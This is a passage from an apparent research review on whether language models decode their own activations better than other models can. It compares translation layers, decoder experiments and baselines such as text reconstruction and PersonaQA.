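A fair comparison would withhold the vector from both decoders, but the researchers don't report Llama's score without it. If the vector adds 4.1 points to Llama's score when predicting Qwen, as it does to Qwen's own, Llama would score 50.0 without it. Qwen would then lead by 9.9 points with or without the vector, so reading activations would contribute nothing to its lead. If the vector makes no difference to Llama's score, Qwen's lead without it is 5.8 points, and the other 4.1 come from Qwen's better use of the vector. The share of the lead that needs no activation could be below 59%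 only if the vector makes Llama's predictions worse. A badly learned translation might do that, although a decoder should learn in training to ignore an input that doesn't help.

A decoder can get 60% of the replies right without the one input that identifies the other prompt, partly because the position of a patch is itself informative. Belinda Li, the first author of these experiments, warns in the essay *Introspective Interpretability* (2026) that trivial rules can answer many questions of this type. For example, anyone can guess that "Paris" and "capital" matter more to the answer than "the" does.

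The researchers tried to prevent this by balancing changed and unchanged answers and limiting how often any one position appears, but their counts for Llama still contain strong patterns. A patch to the last token of the subject in the first eight layers changes the answer in 1,101 of 1,203 training examples. A patch to the relation, such as "is the capital of", in the last eight layers changes it in only 55 of 847.

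A simple rule could look only at the type of token and the block of layers, then predict the more common outcome for that combination. It can tell the original answer from the other options, but it can't distinguish among those others, because only the activation indicates which one is the answer to the second prompt. On the training counts, this rule is right about 75% of the time and has an F1 of about 74. The copy of Llama scores 73.9 on the test examples without the activation, so it predicts whether the answer changes no better than the rule does.

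Qwen, with the vector, scores slightly higher than the copy on that part, at 75.1. The copy's remaining lead must therefore come from naming the right answer, where it scores 50.8 against Qwen's 47.6. A decoder benefits there from giving the same answers as the target.

Removing the layer numbers or the token name from the question made little difference. Without the layer numbers, Qwen scored 65.0 on itself and Llama 49.7, and without the token name they scored 63.9 and 47.3. But these controls don't show that position is unimportant, because the decoder can still get it from the vector. When the researchers trained Llama to name the token and layers from the vector and the text, it was right 98.7% of the time. Removing only the vector leaves the position in the question. Only a decoder trained without the vector, the layer numbers and the token name would show how well it can predict from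 the text of the prompt alone.

### Running the question again

A copy could use the text better than another model can by answering the question itself. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced the comparison between a model trained to predict itself and another model trained to predict it, and suggested self-simulation as a natural mechanism. For example, a model asked whether its answer to some prompt would be an even number could compute the answer internally and check whether it is even, without writing it down.

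On the hint task, a copy of the target could answer the president question with and without the hint, find that removing the hint changes its answer from B to A, and reply accordingly. If the target nearly always follows hints, the copy only needs its answer without the hint, because removing the hint changes the output whenever that answer isn't B. On the patching task, the copy can name the answer by self-simulation alone whenever the patch has no effect, because the target then gives its usual answer to the Paris prompt.

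The other model can simulate too, but it arrives at its own answers rather than the target's. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, used a version of the hint task with Qwen3-8B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and found that the correct replies for the two models agree on only 53% of examples. A decoder that predicted itself perfectly and assumed the target would behave the same way would therefore score about 53 on the target. In the experiment by Li, Guo and colleagues, Llama scored 58.1 on Qwen and Qwen scored 56.7 on Llama. The comparison is rough, because the wording of the hints affects how often two models agree, but it suggests that even after training on the target's behaviour, neither decoder scored much higher than it could have by describing itself.

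Patching a model's activations also provides some evidence. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on the hint task while keeping its ordinary answers close to what they had been. They then took pairs of questions on which it behaved differently and patched activations from one into the other, once while the model answered the question and once while it predicted the effect of removing the hint. Patches that shifted the answer tended to shift the prediction in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89 across layers and token positions. One would expect this if the model predicts its behaviour by reusing the computation that produces it.

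Some correlation is inevitable because both prompts contain the same question, and a patch that garbles the question will disturb any reply to it. When the researchers trained Qwen without holding its answers steady, the correlation was 0.53. The rise from 0.53 to 0.89 is therefore better evidence of reuse than 0.89 alone. It isn't clear how far this applies to the decoders of Li, Guo and colleagues. The training objective for those decoders has no term to hold ordinary answers steady, so they may be more like the Qwen model with the 0.53 correlation.

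Self-simulation would give the copy an advantage, but not privileged access as Belinda Li defines it. Her definition requires a comparison with an outside model that has equal resources for training and prediction, and access to the target's inputs and outputs. That model could run the target with and without the hint and get every reply right. In the hint experiment, Llama couldn't query Qwen while making its predictions, whereas the copy of Qwen could run nearly the same weights. Lindsey (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He attributes the advantage in self-prediction to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, which needn't involve explicit awareness of its own processing. The advantage may also be limited to narrow tasks, since Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found none in *Would this change your answer?*, which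 tested the same two models on a much wider range of prompt edits.

Shared knowledge alone could explain the hint results, if it includes shared mistakes and a shared tendency to follow hints. A close relative of the target model, such as Llama-3-8B, would help to test this, especially on questions where the two models react differently to the hint. Li, Guo and colleagues used only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in the hint experiment.

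## Does the advantage come from shared representations?

In the hint task, a copy of the target had an advantage even though no decoder received an activation. When a decoder describes a feature, however, the vector is its only information about that feature, and a decoder from another family doesn't initially share the target's coordinates. If that mismatch is why such decoders do worse, translating the vector into their coordinates more accurately should bring their performance closer to the copy's.

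The evidence mostly supports this explanation. When Llama-3.1-70B started with a better translation, it closed 39% to 93% of its deficit, depending on the test. In another experiment, an unrelated decoder with half as many parameters as the target came within about 4% of the copy's score. Two other attempts to use one model's activations in another failed almost completely, but one had no translation layer, and in the other the researchers didn't train the receiving model.

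### The same information in different coordinates

Suppose a model's activation at the end of a sentence is h = (2, 1). A copy computes exactly the same thing in coordinates rotated by 90 degrees, so its activation is h′ = (−1, 2). The dot product of the two is

$$2 \times (-1) + 1 \times 2 = 0$$

which is also what one would get from two vectors with nothing in common. Yet a single matrix turns the copy's activation back into the original:

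$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Anything one can infer from h can therefore also be inferred from h′. A low dot product between two models' activations may mean only that their coordinates differ, so it doesn't show whether the activations hold the same information.

Finding the matrix requires activations from both models for the same texts. If a second sentence gives (1, 3) in the original, it gives (−3, 1) in the copy, and the pairs of activations from the two sentences are enough to determine the matrix's four entries. For two models with vectors of 4,096 numbers, determining the matrix takes at least 4,096 such pairs.

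Qwen3-8B had a harder task than this when it described the features of Llama-3.1-8B. It received no matching pairs of activations, so its translation layers had to learn from whether the resulting descriptions were right. In the test with 1,024 training features per layer, those features could cover at most a quarter of the space's dimensions. No method could have learned a complete translation from them, which may be one reason Qwen did so badly in that test.

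Some comparisons between models don't depend on coordinates. In the original model, the dot product of the two sentences' activations is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. In the copy it is (−1) × (−3) + 2 × 1 = 5 as well, because a rotation doesn't change the relations among a model's own vectors. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of similarity between networks, compares two models using these relations.

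### How similar are the models?

Li, Guo and colleagues suspected that a decoder does better when its activations resemble the target's. They measured the resemblance in two ways. One is the average dot product between the activations of the decoder *D* and the target *T* for the same text *x*, layer ℓ and token position *t*:

$$s_{\text{dot}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\ell,t}\big[\langle h^{D}_{\ell,t}(x),\, h^{T}_{\ell,t}(x)\rangle\big]$$

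The results are percentages, so the researchers presumably scaled every vector to length one, which makes 100% the score for identical directions.

The other measure uses the target's SAE features. For each feature direction *v*, the researchers took the passages on which the feature responds most strongly, computed the response of both models' activations along *v*, and correlated the responses token by token:

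$$s_{\text{SAE}} = \mathbb{E}_{\ell,v}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \mid v}\big[\mathrm{corr}_t\big(\langle h^{D}_{\ell,t}(x), v\rangle,\ \langle h^{T}_{\ell,t}(x), v\rangle\big)\big]$$

The table sets both measures beside the decoders' simulator scores for full activations:

| Decoder | Dot-product similarity | SAE-pattern similarity | Score on full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 93.7% | 49.3 |
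| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 88.6% | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained translation | 21.5% | 54.3% | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 21.1 |

The order is the same in every column. Li, Guo and colleagues plotted similarity against description quality for all their tests and found a generally positive correlation with a few outliers. They don't report a correlation coefficient, and one based on four decoders wouldn't mean much, since the models also differ in size, family and training. The clearest outlier is Llama-3.1-70B, which has low similarity but gets the same simulator score on held-out features as the copy.

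Qwen's 0.1% is what the rotation example would lead one to expect. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so a model with exactly the same content as Llama in unrelated coordinates would also score about zero. The SAE measure has the same problem, because it applies Llama's feature directions to Qwen's untranslated activations. In the rotation example, between the two sentences, the response along the direction (0, 1) rises from 1 to 3 in the original model but falls from 2 to 1 in the rotated copy.

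Qwen also has 36 layers, while Llama has 32, and it splits text into tokens differently, so a given layer number and token position may not correspond across the two models. The researchers measured Llama-3.1-70B after translation but Qwen without it, so the difference between those two rows is hard to interpret.

Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have a similarity of 97%, which two models that began from separate random weights would be very unlikely to reach. Llama-3.1-8B was therefore probably made by training Llama-3-8B further, which would explain why the Llama-3-8B decoder needs no translation layer and ties with the copy.

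Layers also seem to largely share coordinates. Li, Guo and colleagues removed the layer number from the question in 100 test prompts, and 77% of the tokens in the decoder's descriptions stayed the same. When they gave a wrong layer number instead, 75% stayed the same. They suggest that features from different layers may occupy roughly similar spaces. If so, the copy can treat a vector from any layer in much the same way, while Qwen has to learn a separate translation for each of 31 layers.

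### Do unrelated models hold the same information?

Testing whether Qwen and Llama differ in content or only in coordinates requires translating one model's activations into the other's coordinates before comparing them. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* for seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a map for each of the 42 ordered pairs of models. Each map takes one model's activations at the last token of a prompt, from all layers, and predicts the other model's activations for the same prompt. It builds each predicted layer from a weighted mixture of the first model's layers, then applies the same translation to every layer.

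The researchers had only about 1,000 conversations for training and validation. For each of 300 new prompts, they checked which of the second model's real activations was closest to the translated one. The closest activation came from the same prompt in 81% to 85% of cases, compared with about one in 300 by chance. Evidently, both models represent much of what distinguishes one prompt from another, and the translation preserves it.

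Finer detail survives less well. The sets of five nearest neighbours in the two spaces had an average overlap of 0.41 to 0.43, measured as the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours across both sets. Sharing three of the five gives 3/7, or 0.43. The researchers also trained probes (simple classifiers) on one model's activations to detect false answers to trivia questions, then applied them to another model's translated activations. The probes scored between 0.66 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

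Sudakov and colleagues start from the view, based on earlier work, that independently trained models differ more in their coordinates and the depth at which information appears than in what they encode. Their results support this for the broad content of a prompt, but give less reason to think that every detail in one model has a counterpart in the other. The maps also worked less well when Gemma was one of the models, so translation quality may depend on the pair of models.

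Depth also matters for the translation. When the researchers paired each layer with a single layer at the same relative depth, the right activation came closest in only 69% to 76% of cases. Qwen's translation layers in the feature experiment are similarly limited, since each receives a vector from only one layer of Llama.

### A better start for a larger decoder

Llama-3.1-70B allows a more direct test, because Li, Guo and colleagues trained it to describe Llama-3.1-8B's features twice. In one run, the translation layers began as random matrices. In the other, the researchers first ran both models on the same web texts and fitted each matrix to bring the target's activations as close as possible to the decoder's:

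$$\min_{\Pi_\ell}\ \lVert h^{D}_{\ell,t} - \Pi_\ell\, h^{T}_{\ell,t} \rVert_2$$

Both runs then used LoRA to train the decoder on feature descriptions. The decoder is the same model in both runs, with the same general ability and knowledge, so any difference in scores comes from the translation.

| Test | Random start | Pre-trained start | Copy of the target (LoRA) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
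| Held-out features, judge | 63.9 | 74.1 | 76.0 | 84% |
| Held-out features, simulator | 39.5 | 45.2 | 45.6 | 93% |
| Full activations, simulator | 12.6 | 33.8 | 50.6 | 56% |
| Activation differences, simulator | 12.2 | 20.6 | 34.0 | 39% |

The better start removes nearly all of the deficit on held-out features and nearly triples the score on full activations. Without it, a model almost nine times the size of the target did worse than a simple lookup of old labels, mostly because it received the vectors in a form it couldn't use.

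The random start probably looks worse here than it would with full fine-tuning. Li, Guo and colleagues trained the translation layers with low-rank updates. These updates can correct a matrix in only a limited number of directions, so a matrix that starts out random stays mostly random. The researchers trained every entry of Qwen's translation layers, which may be why Qwen did better than the 70B model on full activations.

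With the pre-trained start, the 70B model is still 16.8 points behind the copy on full activations. This gap isn't good evidence of self-knowledge, because the translation is still poor. The translated activations have a dot-product similarity of only 21.5% with the decoder's own. As written, the formula also pairs layers with the same number, although the decoder has 80 layers and the target has 32, so the target's last layer would correspond to a layer less than halfway through the decoder. The results of Sudakov and colleagues suggest that a better choice of layers would help.

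If an outside model can catch up with the copy by learning a matrix, the copy's advantage came from sharing the original model's format. That is a reason to doubt privileged access in the strict sense, although Li, Guo and colleagues present the effect of similarity as part of their case for it.

### One small decoder for several targets

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) gives outside decoders a far more powerful translation layer, an adapter with about 241 million trainable parameters. The adapter turns a single activation into 64 vectors, which the decoder takes as input in place of 64 word embeddings.

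Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers freeze the decoder and train only the adapter, on about 357,000 short texts. The aim is for the decoder to reproduce the text that led to the activation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = -\frac{1}{i+1}\sum_{j=0}^{i} \log p\,(t_j \mid z_1, \dots, z_{64},\ t_0, \dots, t_{j-1})$$

Here *t₀* to *tᵢ* are the tokens up to the position of the activation, and *z₁* to *z₆₄* are the adapter's output vectors. The decoder only has to be able to recover the words from these vectors, which don't have to imitate its own activations.

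In the second stage, the researchers train the adapter together with a LoRA on the decoder, using about 951,000 questions and answers about such texts. A typical question is "What was this person's profession?" The decoder receives the question and the 64 vectors, but not the text.

When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decodes its own activations in this experiment, it too receives them through an adapter that started from random weights, whereas the copy in the feature experiment received the vectors unchanged. This removes much of the advantage of sharing coordinates, although the adapter's task may still be easier when the two models are the same.

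The main comparison is between this self-decoder and Qwen3-4B, an unrelated model with half as many parameters. The test has 1,500 questions, and the activations come from layer 27 of the target. One of the metrics is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, then combines the fraction of each text that the series makes up. A wrong answer can therefore score well. For example, "a German chemist" scores 0.67 against the reference "a Polish chemist" because two of the three words match.

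| Questions | Number | Self-decoding | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, adapter-only transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (topic, tone, emotion) | 593 | 0.286 | 0.289 | 0.277 |
| Facts from Wikipedia | 700 | 0.295 | 0.265 | 0.240 |
| One-sentence summary | 207 | 0.264 | 0.270 | 0.266 |
| All | 1,500 | 0.286 | 0.274 | 0.257 |

Self-decoding leads Qwen3-4B by 0.012 overall. The researchers repeatedly resampled the 1,500 questions to see how much this lead depends on the choice of questions, and got a 95% confidence interval of 0.002 to 0.022, so the lead is probably real but could be tiny. The self-decoder gave the higher-scoring answer to 53.5% of the questions. On BERTScore, which compares meanings rather than exact words, the lead is 0.010 and the interval just reaches zero. With Gemma-3-4B as the target, self-decoding is 0.004 ahead on ROUGE-L and 0.004 behind on BERTScore, and both intervals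 include zero.

For Llama, the whole lead comes from the fact questions. Qwen3-4B is slightly ahead on comprehension and summaries, but 0.030 behind on facts. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* explains this by saying that facts require more precision, since a small translation error might replace one person with another without changing the topic. That is plausible, but shared knowledge would have the same effect, and an 8-billion-parameter model is also likely to store more facts than one with 4 billion.

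### Can a larger outsider beat the copy?

The researchers also varied the size of the outside decoder. On the same Llama activations, Qwen3-0.6B scores 0.239, Qwen3-4B 0.274, Qwen3-8B 0.283 and Qwen3-14B 0.296. Llama scores 0.286 when decoding its own activations, so Qwen3-8B nearly matches it and Qwen3-14B exceeds it. Qwen3-14B also has a higher BERTScore than Llama, 0.388 to 0.379.

Both decoders used activations from layer 27, and their training recipes differ only in how the researchers divided each batch of examples between steps. Still, a lead of 0.010 is about the size of the difference between Llama and Qwen3-4B, and the confidence interval for that difference only just excludes zero. There is no interval for the 14-billion-parameter model.

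A more serious problem is that Qwen3-14B also wrote the questions and reference answers, for both training and testing. ROUGE-L gives higher scores for matching words, and a decoder would more easily reproduce its own phrasing. The smaller Qwen models may benefit too, if their style is similar. The result still counts against the idea that the copy has a large advantage that no outsider can match, but it doesn't establish that a larger outsider decodes Llama better than Llama does.

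Even so, none of these decoders is very accurate. Two language models checked a sample of Qwen3-4B's answers about its own activations. They judged 64% to 70% of the answers to fact questions to be at least partly right about the topic, but only 24% to 30% to be at least partly right about the details. A test on which every decoder makes many mistakes may not show differences between them.

### Is the skill of describing specific to one target?

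Adapter-only transfer separates translating another model's activations from answering questions about them. The researchers froze the LoRA that Qwen3-4B had learned from its own activations and trained only a new adapter for Llama's activations. This scored 0.257, or 94% of what the same decoder reached when its LoRA was also trained on Llama's activations. Most of what the LoRA learned from Qwen's activations therefore also applied to Llama's.

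In the opposite direction, Qwen3-4B decoded its own activations well with a LoRA trained on Llama's. It scored 0.260, slightly above the 0.254 of the version trained on Qwen's activations throughout. The comparison isn't exact, because the self-trained version used a LoRA with a quarter of the rank and different learning rates. But there is no sign that training a model on its own activations teaches it anything special about them.

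The translations also work for other model families. The same small decoder scored between 0.266 and 0.299 on activations from two Gemma models and Yi-1.5-34B, with the highest score on Yi.

### Two failures

Other attempts to decode across families have gone much worse. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues used the LatentQA method to train Mistral's Ministral-8B-Instruct on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then tested it on simple facts, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or a star's constellation. Across six categories, Ministral answered between 0% and 20% of the questions correctly. Llama, decoding its own activations from the same layer, answered between 30% and 83% correctly.

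Ministral can answer such questions, since it got between 39% and 78% right when it decoded its own activations. The problem must therefore lie in the combination of the two models. The researchers trained Ministral directly on Llama's vectors without a translation layer, so it had to learn both the new coordinates and the task with its ordinary weights. The training questions were about conversations and the test questions were about facts, so whatever translation it learned also had to carry over to new material. Qwen's scores fell sharply in a similar situation, when it moved from features to full activations.

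The same study also tried Patchscopes, this time with a fitted translation, and Ministral averaged 8% correct answers. But Llama reached only 12% on its own activations, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much accuracy is lost in crossing between models.

In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) tested whether activations from a Pythia model with 160 million parameters could help one with 410 million answer questions that require several steps of reasoning. A linear map predicted the direction of the larger model's activations with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 is perfect, but using the translated activations made the larger model less accurate. It answered 8.8% of 396 questions correctly without help, and 0.3% when the researchers replaced its activations in one layer with translated ones.

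Part of the problem was that the translated vectors were too short, with an average length of about 0.85, compared with about 69 for the larger model's own activations. But rescaling them raised the score only to 0.8%. Adding a small amount of the translated vector to the existing activation gave 9.3%, which is not a reliable improvement. To check the method, the researchers removed the larger model's own activations and put them back, and its score didn't change.

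A cosine of 0.97 is less impressive than it sounds. Two vectors of length one with this cosine differ at right angles by

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.97^2} \approx 0.24$$

or about a quarter of their length. If the part of an activation that distinguishes one question from another is smaller than that, the error can drown it out. This seems to have happened here, because translated activations from the wrong question did almost exactly as much damage as those from the right one.

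In the Pythia experiment, the larger model had to continue its own computation from the translated vectors, not just describe them, without being trained to do so. It also had the whole question in its prompt, so the smaller model had little to add, and even a written message from the smaller model didn't help. Zhang and Xin limit their conclusion to this pair of models, one kind of task and one layer. The experiment is still relevant to decoding because it shows that a good fit between activations doesn't guarantee that a model can use the translated vectors.

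### Why some translations work

The experiments differ mainly in what their translations were trained on and whether the decoder could adapt. The last column gives the outside decoder's score as a share of the copy's score. These shares are only roughly comparable because the experiments use different tests and metrics.

| Decoder and target | Translation | What the translation learned from | Training of the decoder | Share of the copy's score |
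|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | One vector to 64 | Rebuilding text, then questions | LoRA | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-3.1-8B | One matrix per layer | Matching activations, then feature labels | LoRA | 67% (full activations) |
| Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B | One matrix per layer | Feature labels only | Full | 42% (full activations) |
| Ministral-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | – | LatentQA | 13% |
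| Pythia-410M, Pythia-160M | One matrix | Matching activations | None | No decoding |

The best result comes from the only translation trained on full activations with an objective that depended on the decoder's output. Text reconstruction gives the adapter information about every word, while a feature label gives it only a short phrase. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports that all its scores fell without the text reconstruction stage.

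Matching activations is a less suitable goal, because it rewards a translation for getting the parts of a vector that vary most right, whether or not they matter. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, with variances of 99 and 1 across texts. A translation that reproduces the first and ignores the second accounts for 99% of the variance. But if the city's name depends on the second coordinate, no decoder can recover the name from the translation. Training on descriptions afterwards can correct this. The 70B decoder had that training, but the Pythia model didn't.

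### What would a remaining gap show?

If an outside decoder does worse than the copy even with a translation that loses nothing relevant, different coordinates can't be the reason. The copy might do better because it knows the same facts as the target, or because it is better at decoding any model's activations. Researchers would have to rule out both explanations before attributing the advantage to self-knowledge. They could control for general decoding ability by testing each model on the other's activations, as in the patching experiment, and for shared facts by using questions on which the two models' knowledge agrees.

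It is hard to know whether a translation has lost anything relevant, and the Pythia result shows that a high similarity score isn't enough to rule this out. Researchers could instead apply a fixed random rotation to the target's activations and make the copy learn a translation from scratch, with the same data and the same kind of translation layer as Qwen. The rotation would preserve all the information in the vectors, and the decoder would still be the same model. If the copy's score then dropped to Qwen's level, shared coordinates would account for its entire lead. If it dropped only halfway to that level, the remaining half of the lead would need another explanation.

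The self-decoder in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* comes closest to this control because it also has to learn an adapter, and its lead over an unrelated model of about the same size is only 0.003. But a small gap doesn't rule out self-knowledge either. The questions in that experiment are about the text and can be answered from it, so a decoder that can recover the words from the activation can answer them without knowing anything about the model that produced the activation.

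## Does the decoder read the activation or answer from its own knowledge?

Suppose the target has processed the words "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin", and a decoder reports that the country's currency is the New Zealand dollar. As with the question about Alice's country of origin, the decoder may have read the answer from the activation or added it from its own weights.

Self-decoding is the hardest case to interpret, because a copy of the target would add the same fact that the target would. Let *r* be the fraction of questions on which the decoder reads the target's answer from the activation, and *k* the fraction of the rest on which its own answer happens to be the same as the target's. Then

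$$\text{agreement with the target} = r + (1 - r)\,k$$

A copy of the target might have a *k* of 0.95. It would score 0.95 if it read no answers from the activation and 0.975 if it read half of them. An unrelated decoder that shares fewer facts with the target might have a *k* of 0.70. If neither decoder read any answers, the copy would still lead by 25 points. To measure *r*, researchers need questions on which *k* is close to zero.

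### Answering without an activation

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues first checked whether an existing test requires activations. The test has six categories of simple facts, the same ones on which Ministral failed to read Llama's activations. They trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the LatentQA method and gave it the target's activations from every token of a short text, followed by a question. As a baseline, they gave the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the text instead of activations, with the same question. They counted an answer as correct if the right word appeared within the first 20 tokens.

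| Question | Number of examples | Trained decoder | Input text only | Reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 128 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Dish's country | 36 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Product's company | 864 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 176 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
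| Average of the categories | – | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For Llama, the trained decoder and the text-only baseline both average 0.64. When Ministral is both target and decoder, the baseline leads 0.68 to 0.61. The tie for Llama depends on counting every category equally. Weighting categories by number of examples would put the trained decoder ahead, about 0.71 to 0.66, because it does better on the two large categories about athletes. Some of that lead may come from the 20-token limit, since an ordinary chat model often takes longer to reach the answer.

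The trained decoder never received the text, so despite the tie, it must have learned from the activations that the text was about New Zealand. It needed nothing else from them, because it could supply the country's currency from its own knowledge.

This baseline has a weakness that applies only to copies. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) point out that a copy of the target that reads the same text can compute the same activations internally, so it still has access to the target's internal states. They trained such a model as a control, and it did about as well as a decoder with activations, but they don't consider that single early run strong evidence. The text-only baseline should also include a model with different knowledge, to test whether a question depends on anything specific to the target.

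### Reconstructing the text first

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues next tested how much of the input text the activations preserve. They trained models to reconstruct a target model's input from its layer-15 activations, using 8.8 million passages from a web search dataset. They scored the reconstructions with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share and is 100 for identical texts.

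Given the activations at every token position, Llama reconstructed the test inputs almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 95. From the last token's activation alone, the best model scored only 13. It tended to preserve the sentence's structure but lose the names. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

The ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text, without any activations. With the nearly perfect reconstructions, it again averaged 0.64 (last column of the table). With text reconstructed from a single activation, it averaged 0.31. The untrained Patchscopes method got 0.38 from a single activation, but it had one attempt for each of the decoder's layers and needed only one to be right. With a single attempt on the layer-15 activation, it got about 0.10.

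A decoder could therefore get most of these answers by recovering the text and then answering from its own knowledge. The experiment shows that the test can't rule this out, but not that decoders work this way.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, used the same two steps as a decoding method. One model reconstructs the text from a single activation without seeing any question, and a separate model answers questions from the reconstruction. They then trained the first model further by having it write several reconstructions and teaching it to prefer the better ones. On questions about short texts that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had processed, a copy of Llama trained this way scored 0.608. The best decoder that answered directly from the activation, also a copy of Llama, scored 0.492.

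Qwen3-4B scored 0.624 with the new method. Before the preference training it had trailed the copy, 0.389 to 0.458, so the copy's lead disappeared with better training. Both decoders' scores may be too high, because the model that judged the answers also supplied the rewards in training. After four rounds, 37% of Qwen's reconstructions were highly repetitive. Still, for questions about the content of a text, there is little evidence that the decoder has to be a copy of the target.

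### Facts that only the target has learned

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of facts about 72 invented people, to test whether decoders can read a target's knowledge. Each person has a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. The researchers had language models write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, then fine-tuned the target, but not the decoder, on these texts. At test time, the target processed only "My name is" followed by a name. The decoder had to complete phrases such as "The favorite food of x", with the target's activations in place of x.

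The facts come in three versions. In the plain version they fit the person's name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, eats biryani and likes cricket. In the shuffled version the researchers redistribute the facts among the people, so Mohammad Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. In the fantasy version the words themselves are invented, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

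The table shows how often the trained Llama decoder answered correctly. In the third column of scores, the target has learned the shuffled facts, but an answer counts as correct if it matches the plain facts.

| Attribute | Plain | Shuffled | Shuffled target, plain answers | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| Food | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Drink | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
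| Music genre | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Sport | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Board game | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

Shuffling the facts reduced the decoder's accuracy on countries from 72% to 3%, though it should have made little difference if the decoder had been reading the target's knowledge. The decoder's answers still followed the stereotypes, matching the plain version's country in 94% of cases, so it evidently recovered the name and guessed the rest.

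It is less clear whether this guess came from the decoder or the target. The target is also a Llama model, and fine-tuning it on a few dozen invented people would not necessarily erase its association between the name Mohammad Aziz and Pakistan. The activation may have contained that association, in which case the decoder read something real about the target, but not the fact the researchers had taught the target.

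Patchscopes did better than the trained decoder on two shuffled attributes, with 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games. To see how much of this was luck, the researchers asked an ordinary Llama the same questions without activations, giving it as many attempts as Patchscopes. Llama scored 0.19 on both.

The zeros in the fantasy version are the most striking result, because the target recalled between 50% and 92% of those facts, depending on the attribute, when prompted with phrases like "Gravos Brixuna is from". The decoder can't guess these facts from the name. But the zeros don't prove that decoders can't read a target's knowledge, because the test is difficult for two other reasons. The decoder would have to spell out words like "Zephyrball" that it has never encountered. And a target that has only processed "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't need to retrieve the person's favourite sport,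 so the fact may be in its weights but not in the activation.

Another of their experiments avoids both problems. The target, trained on the shuffled facts, processed a description of someone's country and tastes that ended with "Their name is", so it should have been about to produce the name. The decoder had learned the plain facts, so it knew all the names but linked them to different descriptions than the target did. Given activations from near the target's last layer, it produced part of the right name in 14% of cases, compared with none when the target had also learned the plain facts. It never got a full name right. The decoder apparently did read some of the target's knowledge from the activations, perhaps because late activations are close to the next word the model will write.

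### Teaching the decoder the facts

If decoders fail because they lack the target's knowledge, teaching them that knowledge should help. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues made a larger fantasy set with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. They taught the target about all 200 people and the decoder about 160 of them, then trained the decoder to answer questions about activations and tested it on the other 40 people. In a second experiment, they kept the decoder that had been taught about the 160 people but took the activations from an ordinary Llama, which had not been trained on any of the 200.

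They also trained a linear probe on the informed target's activations. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum.

| Attribute | Decoder, informed target | Decoder, ignorant target | Probe, informed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Food | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
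| Music genre | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Sport | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Board game | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

In the first column, the decoder's average score rose from zero to 0.24 on people it had never learned about. But it scored 0.27 when the target had no relevant knowledge, where a faithful decoder would have scored zero. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers describe the second test as using names that the decoder knows, which should make it easier. Even so, the two scores are too close for the first column to be evidence that the decoder read the target's knowledge.

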